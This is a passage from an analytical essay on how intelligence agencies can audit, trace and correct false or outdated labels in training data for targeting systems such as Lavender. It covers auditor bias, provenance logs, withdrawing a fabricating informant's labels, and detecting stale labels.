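Suppose 10% of the labels are false and auditors reread the reports behind all the labels. If the reports reveal only a fifth of the errors, the auditors will estimate an error rate of 2%. If one convincing informant invented all the false reports, the auditors may find no errors, and a larger sample will only make the agency more confident in the wrong figure. The staff who reportedly found Lavender 90% accurate would likewise have missed any error they shared with the people who built the list.

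The person who made a label is a particularly poor choice to check it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that annotators made more errors on ambiguous cases, measured against the consensus. But they reported fewer errors on those cases when they judged their own answers, with odds about a third lower.

An agency can test its auditors by adding entries it knows to be false to a copy of the file. If the auditors catch 15 out of 20, their detection rate for that kind of error is about 75%. The planted entries may be easier to spot than a real fabricator's, so the test may overstate the detection rate.

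Auditors will also fail to settle some cases. If they resolve 240 of 300 and find no errors, the other 60 labels could still all be wrong, so the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Leaving out the unresolved cases would be reasonable only if they were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. But the agency probably knows little about people who are hard to trace, so their labels may be wrong more often.

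### Provenance and the removal of a source

Comparing sources and auditing labels both work better when each label has a recorded history. A useful record would name the person who first made the claim and every office that passed it on. It would also give the evidence, the definition the labeller used, the dates of the label and its last real check, and the models trained on it.

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It covers the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning and data drift, in which the data gradually stop matching the world. The agencies recommend recording where data come from in a signed log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. They also recommend digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated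 from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

These measures protect a label after somebody has recorded it. A valid signature proves that a particular office issued a report and that nobody has changed it since, but an officer can sign a fabricated report in good faith. Curveball's reports would have passed every cryptographic check. The log would later have let the agencies find every copy.

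Suppose an agency learns that an informant invented his stories. He supplied 120 of the 700 "courier" labels in a training file. Other sources support 40 of those 120, but 15 of the supporting reports repeat his claims. The agency can keep 25 of the labels and should change the other 95 to "unknown", because a bad informant's accusation is no evidence that a man is not a courier. The engineers retrain the model and compare the old and new scores for the same phones. Phones that drop out of the highest-scoring group need urgent review if anyone is still acting on the old score.

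The withdrawal must also cover the informant's indirect influence. If the model flagged someone because of the false labels, and an analyst then labelled that person a courier because of the model's score, deleting the informant's reports will not remove the analyst's label.

An engineer can do something similar before anyone falls under suspicion. She leaves out each source in turn, trains a model on the rest and measures how well it predicts the missing source's labels. If the predictions match 85% of the labels from most sources but only half of one informant's, somebody should look at him more closely. He may be lying, or he may be the only source who knows a different part of the network. This test also misses a fabricator who describes the kind of courier that everyone else expects.

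### Detecting labels that have gone out of date

Software can compare old and new pictures of a building and flag signs of change, such as the fence and painted walls at the school in Minab. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites have changed use, and a change detector flags 80 of them along with 180 sites that haven't. Analysts who checked all 260 flagged sites would find 80 stale labels, compared with about 26 if they checked 260 sites chosen at random. Another 20 stale labels would remain among the 740 unflagged sites, so an audit sample should include some of those sites.

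A clinic can open inside an old barracks without changing how the building looks from above, so the agency also needs maps, business listings or reports from visitors, and a limit on how long a label can stand before it is rechecked. An abrupt change in a phone's calls and daily movements may mean that it has a new owner, or that the same owner has changed jobs or fled his home. The agency should treat the link between phone and person as unknown until somebody has checked it.

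Outdated entries also distort comparisons between sources. If three databases still contain the same old entry and one analyst has seen a recent picture, a latent-class model will treat the analyst as wrong. A fair comparison requires answers that refer to the same date. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that use each source's update history and measure its "freshness", or how quickly it picks up a new value. An agency could measure this by checking when each database registered publicly recorded changes, such as the opening of a school on a known date.

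### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose the traders who travel weekly between markets in one border town carry messages for the armed group, while those in another carry only goods. If every informant, analyst, allied service and label checker believes that both groups carry messages, the agency would see the same reports, agreement between sources, model scores and clean audit results for both towns.

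The towns produce the same data, so no method could tell them apart, however many reports it had. Latent-class models avoid this problem only by assuming that sources err independently. Because that assumption is about how the sources work, the evidence for it has to come from outside the labels.

To tell the towns apart, an investigator needs evidence that would differ between them. She could follow a random selection of traders or examine what they carry. She could also question a captured member of the group about how it sends messages, without first telling him whom she suspects. One reliable observation that contradicts the labels would be more useful than a thousand more reports from people who share the belief behind them.

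Even this would not settle whether a man who carries parcels for anyone who pays, including the group, is a courier. The agency needs a written definition of "courier" before anyone can say how many of its labels are wrong.
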